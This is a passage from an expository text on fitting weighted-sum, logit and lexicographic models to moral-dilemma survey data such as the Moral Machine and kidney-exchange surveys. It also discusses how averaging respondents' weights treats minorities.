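The logit model's S-shaped curve also means that an attribute's effect can change while its weight stays the same. Suppose being younger is worth 2 points to a respondent. If the groups are otherwise equal, the respondent spares the younger group 88% of the time, an effect of 0.76. Now suppose the groups also differ in size, which gives 4 points to the younger group in half the dilemmas and to the older group in the other half. The respondent almost always spares the younger group in the first half and spares it 12%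 of the time in the second. The average is 56%, so the effect of age is now 0.12, but being younger is still worth 2 points. In the Moral Machine's age dilemmas, both groups have the same number of characters, which probably helps make the effect of age look so large.

The results for single characters may show the same thing. In the random dilemmas, a lone girl's probability of being spared was 0.15 higher than a lone adult's, and a lone cat's was 0.16 lower. The cat's penalty is surprisingly small, given that species had the largest effect in the dilemmas designed to test it. This may be because a lone character in a random dilemma often faces a larger group, and visitors who care about numbers will often sacrifice the lone character whoever it is.

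Because an effect pools many people's answers, it also doesn't show how respondents differ. The effect of age would be 0.5 if three quarters of visitors always spared the young and the rest always spared the old. It would also be 0.5 if half always spared the young and the other half tossed a coin.

### A score for a group of characters

Kim and colleagues used the Moral Machine answers to estimate weights directly. They describe each outcome by the characters it saves, as a list of 24 numbers. Twenty of these count the characters of each kind, and the others record circumstances, such as how many people are crossing on red. A table of ones and zeros then translates the list into 18 more abstract features, such as "old" or "doctor". Each feature has a weight, and the score of an outcome is:

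u(Θ) = Σ_d w_d Σ_c A_dc Θ_c

Here Θ_c is the number of saved characters of kind c, A_dc is 1 if that kind has feature d and 0 otherwise, and w_d is the weight of feature d. The logit formula gives the probability that the respondent chooses to swerve, based on the score of the characters saved by swerving minus the score of those saved by staying. The weights are raw part-worths, so they need not sum to 1.

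A smaller table with invented weights shows how this works:

| Feature | Weight | Girl | Old man | Female doctor | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Young | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Female | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Doctor | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Non-human | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Value of one character** | | **1.9** | **0.5** | **1.5** | **0.2** |

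Suppose the car will kill a girl if it stays on course, and two old men and a dog if it swerves. Swerving saves the girl and scores 1.9. Staying on course saves the men and the dog and scores 2 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.2. The difference of 0.7 gives a 67% chance that a respondent with these weights chooses to swerve. If the old men are crossing on red, and this lowers each man's value by 0.2, the difference grows to 1.1 and the chance to 75%.

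The score rises in proportion to the number of characters saved, so a fifth old man adds 0.5, just as the first did. With these weights, one girl (1.9) scores higher than three old men (1.5) but lower than four (2.0). Some people think a child should come before any number of elders. The model can't express that rule, and can fit their answers only by giving one girl more weight than five old men, the largest group on the site.

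An outcome that saves nobody scores 0 in this formula. The dilemmas about numbers set a group against the same group with extra members, which helps to place each character's value above or below zero. But nothing keeps a person's value above zero. If the weight for "criminal" were −1.2, a criminal would be worth 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2. Two plain adults would then score 2.0, and the same two adults plus a criminal would score 1.8. The model would give a 55% chance that the respondent prefers to save only the two adults, even though letting the criminal die helps no one.

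The table has a zero for "doctor" for the old man, who is not a doctor, and also for the dog, to which the feature does not apply. The weight for "non-human" can make up for this only while every dog has the same row of zeros. The dog also has a zero for "old", though dogs do have ages, which the site doesn't record. If a car could distinguish an old dog from a puppy, someone would have to decide whether "old" should mean the same for dogs as for people. Entering a 1 for "old" would give the old dog a value of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3.

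The model can also score people who never appeared on the site. None of the twenty characters is an elderly doctor, but the table gives an elderly male doctor 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. A respondent who values doctors for the patients they will treat in the future might add much less for a doctor close to retirement. The Moral Machine's answers cannot show whether such an interaction between age and occupation exists, because no visitor judged an elderly doctor.

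### Estimating 18 weights from eight answers

A visitor who completes one session gives 13 answers, fewer than the number of weights in the model, so Kim and colleagues also use other people's answers. They assume that the weights of respondents in the same group, such as a country, follow a bell curve around a shared average. They estimate the average, the spread and each person's weights together. If someone's answers provide little evidence of how they value doctors, their estimated weight for doctors stays close to the group's average.

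This hierarchical model also uses links between features. People who give a high weight to babies probably give a high weight to pregnancy too, so an answer about a baby also shifts the estimate for pregnancy. The model estimated average weights for the group and separate weights for each person from 1,287 answers by 99 Danish respondents.

Kim and colleagues tested the hierarchical model on visitors who had completed a session, fitting the weights to each person's first eight answers and predicting the other five. They compared it with three simpler versions. The first gave everybody the same weight for each character, the second gave everybody the same weight for each abstract feature, and the third fitted each person's weights without using anyone else's answers. As the number of respondents rose from 4 to 128, the hierarchical model's predictions kept improving, while the third version's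 did not improve.

The comparison suggests that individuals do differ and that a group's answers help estimate how. It can't be used to test whether people decide by adding up weights, because all four versions are weighted sums. Researchers have since fitted the same data with neural networks, which aren't limited to weighted sums.

Kim and colleagues also looked at how long 1,727 American respondents took to answer. People were slower when the model's predicted chance of swerving was close to 50%, as one would expect if close scores make a choice hard. This is encouraging, but any model that distinguishes close choices from easy ones should show the same pattern.

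### Averaging everyone's weights into one rule

A car with failed brakes needs a single set of weights, even though people's weights differ. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) produced one by estimating separate weights for each of 1,303,778 Moral Machine visitors, from about 18 million answers, and taking the plain average. In an emergency, the car would score each available outcome with the averaged weights and pick the one with the highest score. They propose this as a last resort, for when every technical way out has failed and the law does not settle the matter.

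Noothigattu and colleagues use a model close to a logit model, but with a slightly different S-shaped curve that comes from the normal distribution. Each outcome's score varies randomly around its weighted sum, so the same weights can produce different rankings. They treat the rankings that the averaged weights would produce as the ballots of an imaginary electorate. They prove that the outcome with the highest weighted sum then wins, or ties for first place, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never makes an option lose because it moved up someone's ballot. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions, so there is no need to agree on one of them.

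This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it applies to an imaginary electorate, whose ballots come from the averaged weights. The 1.3 million visitors might have voted differently. Ideally the ballots would match the mix of rankings from all the visitors' separate models, but Noothigattu and colleagues found no straightforward way to calculate the weights that come closest. They averaged the weights instead, which they prove gives the best match to the visitors' average scores.

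They compared the averaged rule with a vote among rankings drawn from the individual models. Across 3,000 test cases, the two methods chose the same winner 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore loses little accuracy, provided that the individual models are right.

That condition is doubtful. Each visitor gave about 14 answers, from which Noothigattu and colleagues estimated 23 weights. In simulations with 20 attributes, they identified the right winner among five options only 74.6% of the time, even with 30 answers per voter. They reply that much of the noise should cancel out when they combine so many people's answers, and another of their simulations supports this. With ten attributes and 30 answers each, doubling the voters from 20 to 40 raised the accuracy from 84.3% to 89.3%. Averaging reduces random errors, but it doesn't remove a prejudice that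 most visitors share.

A plain average also gives some people more influence than others. A visitor who answers consistently has larger estimated weights than one who wavers, and so pulls the average further, as with the two committee members whose raw part-worths were added. Influence varies even more between countries. The 130 countries that Awad and colleagues compare have between 101 and 448,125 respondents each. If every respondent counts equally, the country with the most respondents has more than 4,400 times the influence of the country with the fewest.

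Countries fall into three broad clusters with different priorities. The preference for sparing the young is much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, than in a "Southern" one made up largely of Latin American countries. The visitors also did not represent their countries, since most of those who answered questions about themselves were male, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

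### What a minority gets from the average

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, model a population split into a majority and a minority, in which everyone in a group has the same weights. They count how often averaging everyone's weights gives the minority's preferred choice when the two groups disagree.

Suppose 70 people care only about saving the young and 30 care only about saving those who obey the law. The majority gives youth a weight of 1 and lawfulness a weight of 0, and the minority does the reverse, so the average weights are 0.7 for youth and 0.3 for lawfulness. If the car must choose between saving a child crossing on red and an adult crossing on green, the child scores 0.7 and the adult 0.3, so the car saves the child. The minority is overruled in every one-against-one choice like this and gets its way only when far more of the people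 it favors are at risk, as when three adults crossing on green score 0.9 together and one child crossing on red scores 0.7.

In the general analysis, outcomes can differ by any amount on any mix of attributes, and every direction of difference is equally likely. Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow of length 1. The angle between the arrows measures how far the groups disagree, from 0° for identical weights to 180° for opposite ones. The averaged arrow lies between the two, closer to the majority's. The share of disputes the minority wins is the angle between the majority's arrow and the averaged one, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. In the example, the groups' arrows are 90° apart and the averaged arrow is 23.2° from the majority's, so the minority wins 23.2 / 90, or 25.8%, of the disputes.

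The same calculation for other angles, still with a minority of 30%, gives:

| Angle between the groups | Cases on which they agree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 67% | 28.3% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 120° | 33% | 21.1% |
| 150° | 17% | 12.5% |

The minority makes up 30% of the people but always wins less than 30% of the disputes, and it wins least when it disagrees most with the majority. An ordinary vote on each case would be harsher, because the majority would win every dispute. Feffer and colleagues note that the same would happen if the median of each weight were used, a common alternative to the average.

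With two options, the 98.2% figure measures how often the averaged rule picks the outcome that a majority of the modelled visitors would choose. In the example with the groups 90° apart, the averaged rule would agree with the majority in about 87% of cases. The higher figure for the Moral Machine suggests that its visitors were less sharply split. But it gives people in a minority no reassurance, because a rule that always sided with the majority would score 100%.

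So far everyone has reported their weights truthfully, but if the majority of 70 understands the averaging, it can do better by exaggerating. Suppose it reports a weight of 0.90 for youth and −0.43 for lawfulness, as if it would rather save people who cross on red. The average for lawfulness is then 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1, which is about zero. Lawfulness no longer affects the decision, and the majority gets everything it wants. The minority can't gain anything by changing its report in response. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever both groups settle on reports that neither wants to change, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are nearly opposed and close in size, they may never settle.

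Visitors to a game website seem unlikely to go to this trouble, especially since they answer dilemmas and never state a weight. The danger is greater when the people supplying the weights have a stake in the result, as hospitals ranking their own patients would.

The designers could avoid both problems by picking a respondent at random and adopting that person's weights. The minority would then have a 30% chance of getting its way, and nobody would gain by lying. Economists have long known of this method but mostly find it unattractive, because it leaves so much to chance and ignores everyone but the person chosen. I expect most people would find it unacceptable when the weights determine who a car kills, however fair the odds.

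### Popularity and justification

Even a perfectly fair average would measure only what people prefer, and a widely held preference can still be wrong. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving ruled out distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age. The Moral Machine's visitors strongly favour the young, and they also favour women over men, athletes over large people and executives over homeless people. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the German rule clashes with the public's preference for saving children.

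"The Moral Machine Experiment" gives a reason to distrust some of the preferences it reports. Visitors from countries with greater economic inequality showed a stronger preference for saving people of high status, with a correlation of 0.41 across 98 countries. One explanation the paper suggests is that living with inequality affects people's moral preferences. If so, a car that followed those preferences would further disadvantage the poor, and the large number of responses would not justify that. The site also gave visitors no way to say that both groups had an equal claim to be saved.

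Awad and colleagues reply that public preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy" and that they do not endorse valuing some people above others. They argue that policymakers need to know what the public thinks because people who find the rules repugnant will refuse to buy self-driving cars or tolerate them on the roads. They add that a government that gives children no priority should be ready to explain that choice when a self-driving car kills a child.

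This is a good reason to run the survey, but it doesn't justify programming the answers into a car. Noothigattu and colleagues come closer to doing that. They argue that when even ethicists cannot agree on the right principles, society can fall back on its combined opinions, and that designers can add ethical and legal principles over time. They also ask whether gender and profession should count at all in deciding who lives. Averaging opinions cannot settle this, because somebody has to choose the attributes before anyone can estimate their weights.

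### Replacing personal traits with moral considerations

The later study *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) drops gender, fitness and social status. It uses six attributes: physical harm, psychological harm, moral responsibility for the danger, legality, environmental harm and "fair innings", meaning whether a person has had the chance to live a full life. Fair innings reintroduces age, but with a reason why age might matter.

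The researchers gave 89 Dutch university students 24 scenarios each. In each, the students chose one of two actions by the car or the status quo. The researchers then used a logit model to estimate one set of weights for the whole group, which they call an ethical goal function. They propose to keep updating it as public values change.

The students compared either no harm with minor injury or serious injury with death, but never mild harm with severe harm. The researchers expected that if the two were mixed, people would simply avoid the worse injury and ignore everything else. This makes the other attributes easier to measure, but it leaves out the comparison a car would most need to get right. If a car used the weights to choose between a minor injury to one person and the death of another, it would be relying on a trade-off that no student made.

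Gros and colleagues repeatedly fitted the weights to four fifths of the data and tested them on the rest. The model predicted 63.8% of choices correctly. Guessing among the three options would be right a third of the time, but if the students rarely chose the status quo, guessing between the two actions would be right about half the time. Some of the errors probably reflect disagreement among the students, since the model used one set of weights for all 89 of them.

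## Testing the weighted sum against other models of the same choices

The 63.8% accuracy that Gros and colleagues reported may reflect disagreement among the students, or a weighted sum may have been the wrong model. One way to find out is to fit a more flexible model to the same choices. If it predicts them much better, the weighted sum is missing some pattern in the choices.

### A neural network as a benchmark

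In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) made this comparison with 12.5 million Moral Machine decisions, all from dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their flexible model was a neural network, a program that learns from examples how to combine its inputs. They fitted each model to 80% of the decisions and measured how often it correctly predicted the rest.

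| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every character has the same weight | 57.1% |
| One weight for people, one for animals | 63.0% |
| Simple sum: a weight for each of the 20 kinds of character | 73.2% |
| The same, with penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 76.3% |
| The same, with six further features | 77.1% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |

The simple sum is 4.2 points behind the network, and adding penalties for swerving and illegal crossing closes 3.1 points of that gap. Both penalties can be included in a weighted sum, so most of the gap came from missing attributes rather than from the use of a sum.

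To explain the remaining 1.1 points, Agrawal and colleagues looked for dilemmas where the network did much better than the sum with the two penalties. In one, the car is heading for a pregnant woman crossing illegally, and it can swerve into a cat crossing legally. The sum predicted that 41% of visitors would save the woman. The network predicted 80%, and 78% did. In the sum, the penalties for swerving and illegal crossing together outweighed the difference in value between the woman and the cat. In another, the car is heading for a man and can swerve into a boy. The sum predicted that 42% would save the man, but only 11% did.

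These errors pointed to two of the six contrasts that the site's designers had built in: people against animals, and old against young. Agrawal and colleagues added a feature for each of the six (the other four are number, fitness, gender and status). Each feature applies only when the whole dilemma is a contrast of that kind. Adding the six features closed nearly three quarters of the 1.1-point gap, so the original sum had missed some interactions, and the enlarged sum captured most of them.

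The new features also make a group's score depend on who is on the other side, which the simple sum does not. A bonus that people receive only when they face animals, for example, can make preferences circular. Suppose a man is worth 1, a dog is worth 0.3, and a group of people facing only animals gets a bonus of 1. One man then beats five dogs by 2 to 1.5. Five dogs beat a man with a dog by 1.5 to 1.3, because the mixed group gets no bonus. But a man with a dog beats a man alone by 1.3 to 1. If a car could save only one of these three groups, no choice would be best.

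### Interactions that held up in new experiments

Anyone who searches millions of answers for patterns will find some that are only noise. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) reduced this risk by comparing the weighted sum with the network's predictions instead of the raw answers. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 visitors apparently chose to kill four people and spare a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% chose to kill the people, so the 99.4% is probably an error in the data. The network, which had learned from many dilemmas together, predicted that 17% would choose to kill the people.

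They then added features in four rounds, ending with combinations of three features, such as people crossing illegally in front of the car when the other side is all animals. On this larger set of 15.2 million decisions, the sum with the two penalties was 75.6% accurate. The added features raised accuracy to 76.8%, the same as the network's.

Agrawal and colleagues registered their predictions, then tested three of the patterns on new participants. They recruited 2,086 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

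In the first experiment, participants chose between saving a person and saving a dog. They saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than homeless men, old men or other adult men. The model already had a separate weight for criminals, but fitting the original data also required excluding criminals from the bonus that other people get when the alternative is saving an animal.

The second experiment tested whether adding an adult to each side changed the choice between saving a child and saving an old person. In a weighted sum the two adults cancel out, so the choice should not change. But it did change when the child's side was crossing illegally. Participants held the offence against a child less if no adult was there. Three of the four predicted differences were statistically significant, and seven of the eight comparisons where the researchers expected no difference showed none. A penalty for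 each person crossing on red, as in Kim and colleagues' model, could explain the main result, because the adult adds a second offender. But it would also predict a difference when the old person's side is crossing illegally, and the experiment mostly found none there.

The third experiment involved dilemmas with no crossing signal, where participants could not tell whether anyone was crossing legally. They treated the missing signal as about halfway between legal and illegal when the car was heading for a woman or an athlete, but almost as an illegal crossing when it was heading for a man or a large person.

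### Deciding by one attribute at a time

Other researchers have compared the weighted sum with a simpler model, the lexicographic rule, which ranks options by the most important attribute and uses the next only to break a tie. "Women and children first" is a familiar example. Mohsin, Kang and colleagues tested such rules in *Learning Individual and Collective Priorities over Moral Dilemmas*, using a survey about a plane about to crash with only one life jacket left.

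The 673 participants ranked the passengers in 17 scenarios, each with two, three or four passengers, which gives 30 pairwise comparisons per participant. The passengers differed in age, gender, health, income, number of dependants, chance of survival without the jacket, and how much the jacket would improve that chance. Mohsin and colleagues fitted separate models to each participant's answers and tested them on answers left out of the fitting.

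| Model | Accuracy on the answers used for fitting | Accuracy on the answers held back |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic rule | 78% | 62% |
| Logit model (weighted sum) | 79% | 64% |
| Decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) | 82% | 64% |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 84% | 65% |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 90% | 64% |

The lexicographic rule does almost as well as the others. Mohsin and colleagues suggest that people may use rules of thumb instead of calculating a value for each passenger. But the models had only about 24 answers to learn from, so a better model was unlikely to stand out. The larger network matched 90% of the answers it had learned from but only 64% of the rest, so much of what it learned was noise. With the Moral Machine data, the network needed more than 100,000 decisions to outperform the weighted sums.

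Mohsin and colleagues also searched every possible lexicographic rule for the one that best fitted all of a participant's answers. On average, the best rule matched 79.8% of them, which they compare with the 50% expected from random guessing. But seven attributes, each of which can count in either direction, allow 645,120 rules. If a participant answered 30 questions by tossing a coin, about 460 of those rules would, on average, match at least 24 answers (80%). Many rules make nearly the same predictions, so a match that good isn't certain, but 50% is too low a benchmark for a rule chosen because it fits best.

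After ranking the passengers, participants rated the importance of each attribute from 0 to 10. The order of these ratings agreed only loosely with the order in the best-fitting rules. The average rank correlation was 0.37, so the two orders agreed on about 14 of the 21 pairs of attributes. Participants rated gender and income low, yet many participants' best-fitting rules put both ahead of the chances of survival. Rules that followed the order of the ratings matched 65.2% of the answers, compared with 79.8% for the best-fitting rules.

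Mohsin and colleagues conclude that dilemmas are probably a better guide to someone's priorities than ratings. That seems reasonable, but some of the mismatch must come from the inferred rules, because 30 answers cannot establish the order of seven attributes precisely. A participant can also sincerely believe that survival matters a lot and still ignore a difference of a few percentage points.

### How steep weights imitate a strict order

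A more basic difficulty in testing lexicographic rules against weighted sums is that a weighted sum can reproduce any lexicographic ranking when each attribute has a limited number of categories.

Suppose the hospital committee wants age to decide first, then dependants, then survival. It can give 1 point for good survival, 2 for having dependants, 4 for being an adult and 8 for being a child. Dependants and survival together add at most 3 points, which is less than the 4 points between one age category and the next. Elders therefore score 0 to 3, adults 4 to 7 and children 8 to 11, and among people in the same age category, having dependants always outweighs good survival. In general, the smallest step on each attribute must be worth more than all the lower-ranked attributes can add together. For seven attributes with two categories each, weights of 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 satisfy this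 rule.

The weighted sum's small lead in the life-jacket survey therefore doesn't show that participants traded attributes off against each other. A better test would measure where people hesitate. If a lead of 1 point gives a 73% chance of choosing the higher scorer, the logit model predicts that people will hesitate between two patients who differ only in survival and be nearly certain when the patients differ in age. Someone who works down a list of attributes in order might be just as sure about the last as about the first.

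A weighted sum can't imitate a strict ranking when the lower-ranked quantity has no upper limit, as with the rule that a child comes before any number of elders. If an elder is worth 1 and a child 10, eleven elders outweigh the child. Raising the child's value to 1,000 only raises the number of elders needed to 1,001. A value of 6 is enough to reproduce the rule in the Moral Machine's small groups, so the site's data can't distinguish a person who would never give up the child from one who would do so for seven elders.

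A scorer can represent the strict rule by dropping the assumption that each life adds a constant value. For example, n elders together could be worth n/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for one elder, 0.91 for ten and just under 1 for a million. A child worth 1 then outweighs any number of elders, and saving more elders is still better than saving fewer, but each extra elder soon adds almost nothing. If the scorer also averages over chances, as the committee did with B's missing survival result, saving one elder for certain scores 0.5, slightly more than a 50% chance of saving a million.

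### Why the first pedestrian costs more than the second

People can also depart less drastically from a constant value per life. Habla, Kataria and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,317 Swedes for *Should it stay, or swerve?*, asking what a self-driving car should do when a rock falls into its path. The car can hit the rock, killing its passengers, or swerve and kill the pedestrians on a crossing. Each respondent answered up to ten questions, with one to five passengers and one to five pedestrians in each.

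There were three versions of the survey. In the first, everyone was an adult and nobody was at fault. In the second, the pedestrians were crossing on red, and in the third they were ten-year-old children. Habla and colleagues fitted a model with a cost for each passenger killed, a cost for each pedestrian killed, and a fixed amount in favour of driving straight on. The average respondent is indifferent between the two outcomes when:

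passengers = fixed charge + rate × pedestrians

| Version | Fixed charge | Rate | Passengers to balance one pedestrian | Passengers to balance two pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, nobody at fault | 3.3 | 1.05 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Pedestrians crossing on red | 1.5 | 0.86 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Pedestrians are children | 4.5 | 1.45 | 5.9 | 7.4 |

In the first version, the average respondent needs more than four passengers to balance the first pedestrian, whereas one would be enough if only the number of lives mattered and each had the same value. Balancing the second pedestrian takes about one more passenger, so an extra passenger and an extra pedestrian have roughly equal value. This holds only in the first version, because in the others an extra child counts for more than an extra passenger, and an extra pedestrian crossing on red counts for less.

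The penalty for swerving is the same whatever the size of the groups, so it matters less as they grow. For 100 pedestrians, the first version's figures give about 109 passengers, while a constant ratio of 4.4 passengers per pedestrian would give about 438. Both numbers go far beyond the data, since no group had more than five people. The model also assumes that each additional death on the same side counts equally, so it could not show whether the value of a life changes with group size.

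It is unclear what the penalty for swerving reflects. Swerving always killed pedestrians in this survey, so a reluctance to swerve can't be distinguished from a reluctance to kill pedestrians. Habla and colleagues suggest that respondents may also have blamed the passengers, because without their car there would have been no dilemma.

The average respondent may not resemble many real ones either. In the first version, 53% of respondents always spared the pedestrians, 8% always spared the passengers, and 24% always saved the larger group when there was one. Those who always spared the pedestrians did so even when there were five passengers, and we can't tell from their answers whether more passengers would have changed their choice. The threshold of 4.4 comes partly from averaging these people with those who always saved the larger group.

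### Predicting choices and explaining them

A model can predict most judgements correctly and still be wrong about how people or machines combine attributes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with ten language models in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* They asked each model which of two people was morally better, first describing each person by one act and then by two. They converted the answers into ratings using Elo, a chess rating system that works like a logit model. The summed ratings of the single acts explained 73% of the variation in the ratings of people described by two acts.

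Any rule that counts both acts would predict the ratings fairly well, so that result is not strong evidence for adding. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared descriptions with nearly equal sums. Some combined an exceptional virtue, such as running into a burning building to save a stranger, with a minor wrong, such as punching a friend in an argument. Others combined two minor virtues. All ten language models rated the first kind higher, by an average of 35 points, which corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons instead of 50%.

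The evidence about people is weaker. When 25 human participants judged five such pairs, they agreed with the language models 62% of the time, and the margin of error includes 50%. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 1974 experiment in which a person's worst deed dominated the overall judgement and good deeds only partly made up for it. These studies concern moral character, and people may combine attributes differently when deciding whom to save.

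Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023), in *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics*, reviewed 277 studies and warned that the usual linear models are risky for moral choices. They argued that people often rely on rules of thumb and emotions, and may respect a patient's right to care even when this reduces the total benefit. They recommended using machine learning to find better formulas, much as Agrawal and colleagues did. Some of this criticism is about which attributes to include, since a right can enter a sum as a fixed amount, like the penalty for swerving. A right that no number of lives can outweigh is harder to include, for the same reason as a rule that puts one child before any number of elders.

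Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to how serious a model's mistakes are. The sum that put the cat before the pregnant woman was right 76.3% of the time. In Agrawal and colleagues' larger dataset, the best models were right 76.8% of the time. Because visitors disagree, always predicting the more popular answer to each dilemma would raise that only to 80.4%. That leaves little room for improvement, but one point is about 152,000 decisions, and the errors cluster in particular kinds of dilemma.

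Accuracy may be all that matters for forecasting answers to another survey like the Moral Machine. It isn't enough when a car has to choose between one child and fifty elders, because a weighted sum and a strict rule that agree about small groups can disagree in this case. To choose between the two models, researchers would have to ask about larger groups or find out how people reach their decisions.

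An accurate account of how people decide may still be a bad guide for a car. The final model in Agrawal and colleagues' follow-up predicts choices better partly because it gives people priority over animals only if they aren't criminals. A carmaker would have good reason to leave that exception out.

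## Choosing between kidney patients: scores, interviews and repeated questions

Transplant programmes routinely choose between patients, whereas self-driving cars rarely have to choose whom to hit. Some of these transplant choices arise in kidney exchanges, which help patients whose willing donors have incompatible kidneys. Two such patients can swap donors, and larger groups can swap in a ring. A computer looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney.

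Sometimes several sets are equally large. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a type B donor, while two others each have blood type B and a type A donor. The first patient can swap with either of the other two, but not both. Two people get a kidney either way, so the computer needs a rule for choosing between the two type B patients.

### Eight patients and 28 questions

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, built such a rule from survey answers. They first asked 100 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, which patient attributes should and should not count. Age came first, with 80 in favour and 10 against, though the instructions had used age as an example. Health problems that people see as within a patient's control, such as those caused by drinking, came second, and other health problems third.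 Having dependants was a distant fourth, with 18 in favour.

The researchers gave each of the top three attributes two possible values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. These values make eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people judged every pair, giving 8,092 answers.

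To turn the answers into scores, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of choosing profile i over profile j is:

P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

This is equivalent to the logit model, with p = e^(kS), where S is the score. Only the ratios between the p's matter, so the researchers set p to 1 for the most popular profile. They estimated the scores in two ways, one giving each profile its own number and the other calculating that number from the profile's three attributes.

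| Profile | Scored as a whole | Built from attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 30, drinks rarely, no cancer | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, drinks rarely, cancer | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30, drinks heavily, no cancer | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, drinks rarely, no cancer | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, drinks heavily, cancer | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, drinks rarely, cancer | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70, drinks heavily, no cancer | 0.011 | 0.012 |
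| 70, drinks heavily, cancer | 0.003 | 0.003 |

(The paper prints the last column out of step with its rows. Here each number stands beside the profile it fits.)

The last column can be converted to an additive score. Heavy drinking multiplies a patient's number by 0.132 and cancer multiplies it by 0.291, so a young patient with both gets 0.132 × 0.291 = 0.038. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, with part-worths of 2.42 for being 30, 2.03 for drinking rarely and 1.23 for not having cancer. Rescaled to sum to 1, the part-worths give importance weights of 0.426, 0.357 and 0.217. Importance weights always depend on the ranges of the attributes, so a cancer that was not in remission might well have given health a larger weight.

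### What whole-profile scores buy

Each whole-profile score is estimated separately, so it can capture any interaction among the three attributes. There are signs of a mild interaction between drinking and age. Heavy drinking divides a healthy 30-year-old's score by 9.7 and a healthy 70-year-old's by 6.2, whereas the additive version must divide both by 7.6. The difference may be a real interaction, or it may come from pooling 289 people who disagree. The two columns still rank the eight profiles in the same order, so the additive version works just as well here if only the ranking matters.

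Scoring whole profiles instead of adding up attribute scores soon takes a lot of data, because every extra yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of profiles. Six attributes make 64 profiles and 2,016 pairs, while ten make 1,024 profiles and more than half a million pairs. Researchers don't have to ask about every pair, but each profile has to appear often enough for them to estimate its score. A 50-year-old patient has no whole-profile score until the survey includes a 50-year-old.

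Whole-profile scores also don't measure how much more important it is to save one patient than another. The top profile scores about four times as high as the second because 81% of respondents are predicted to choose it over the other. Freedman and colleagues warn that this does not make saving that patient four times as important.

### Breaking ties in a simulated exchange

Respondents never chose between saving two patients of one kind and three of another, so Freedman and colleagues did not let the scores affect how many people get a kidney. Their program first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then finds the solution of that size whose patients have the highest total score.

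This second step still adds up patients' scores, but adding a constant to every score can't change the result here, because all the solutions contain the same number of patients. The spacing between the scores can still matter. Suppose one set of swaps would save a patient with the best profile and one with the worst, and another would save two patients with the second-best profile. The first set wins by 1.003 to 0.472. If the eight scores instead ran in equal steps from 1 down to 0.993, the second set would win by 1.998 to 1.993.

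The researchers simulated five years of daily matching with both versions, and who got matched hardly changed. Choices between mixed sets like these were presumably too rare, or too evenly balanced, to affect the matches. Since the additive scores give the same ranking, they would probably have produced nearly the same matches.

The ordinary program matched about 62% of patients whatever their profile. The program that used the scores matched the same share overall, but matched patients with the best profile nearly twice as often as those with the worst. Almost all of the change affected patients who are hard to match, either because they have blood type O and can only take a type O kidney, or because their donor has type AB and can only give to a type AB patient. For everyone else, there were usually enough possible swaps that the tie-breaker made little difference.

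A 70-year-old with blood type O would have good reason to object to this rule, even though it only breaks ties. Freedman and colleagues present their method as a demonstration and do not recommend using these weights in a real exchange, which would need to involve patients, donors and doctors and to consider more than two ages.

Their program also treats the 289 respondents as if they shared one opinion. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) uses the same answers to estimate how the weights vary from person to person, assuming that they follow a bell curve. Each time a new pair joins the simulated exchange, its program draws new weights from that curve to score the patients who could receive a kidney from that pair's donor. This resembles picking a respondent at random for each donor, so no single person's views determine all the scores.

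Freedman compared the methods by where each recipient's profile stood in the ranking drawn for the donor, from 1 for the favourite to 8 for the least favoured. The median result was 3.24 with varying weights, 3.66 with the single set of scores and 4.06 with no priorities. All three matched about 62% of patients. The test gives varying weights an advantage, because it scores each match against the same draw that the program used to choose it. Varying weights more clearly helped patients with unpopular profiles, who did better than under the single set of scores because some draws ranked them highly.

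### The same question on ten days

All these methods assume that a person has moral weights that can be measured. If someone would give the kidney to one patient on Monday and to the other on Thursday, an answer collected only once may reflect a passing mood.

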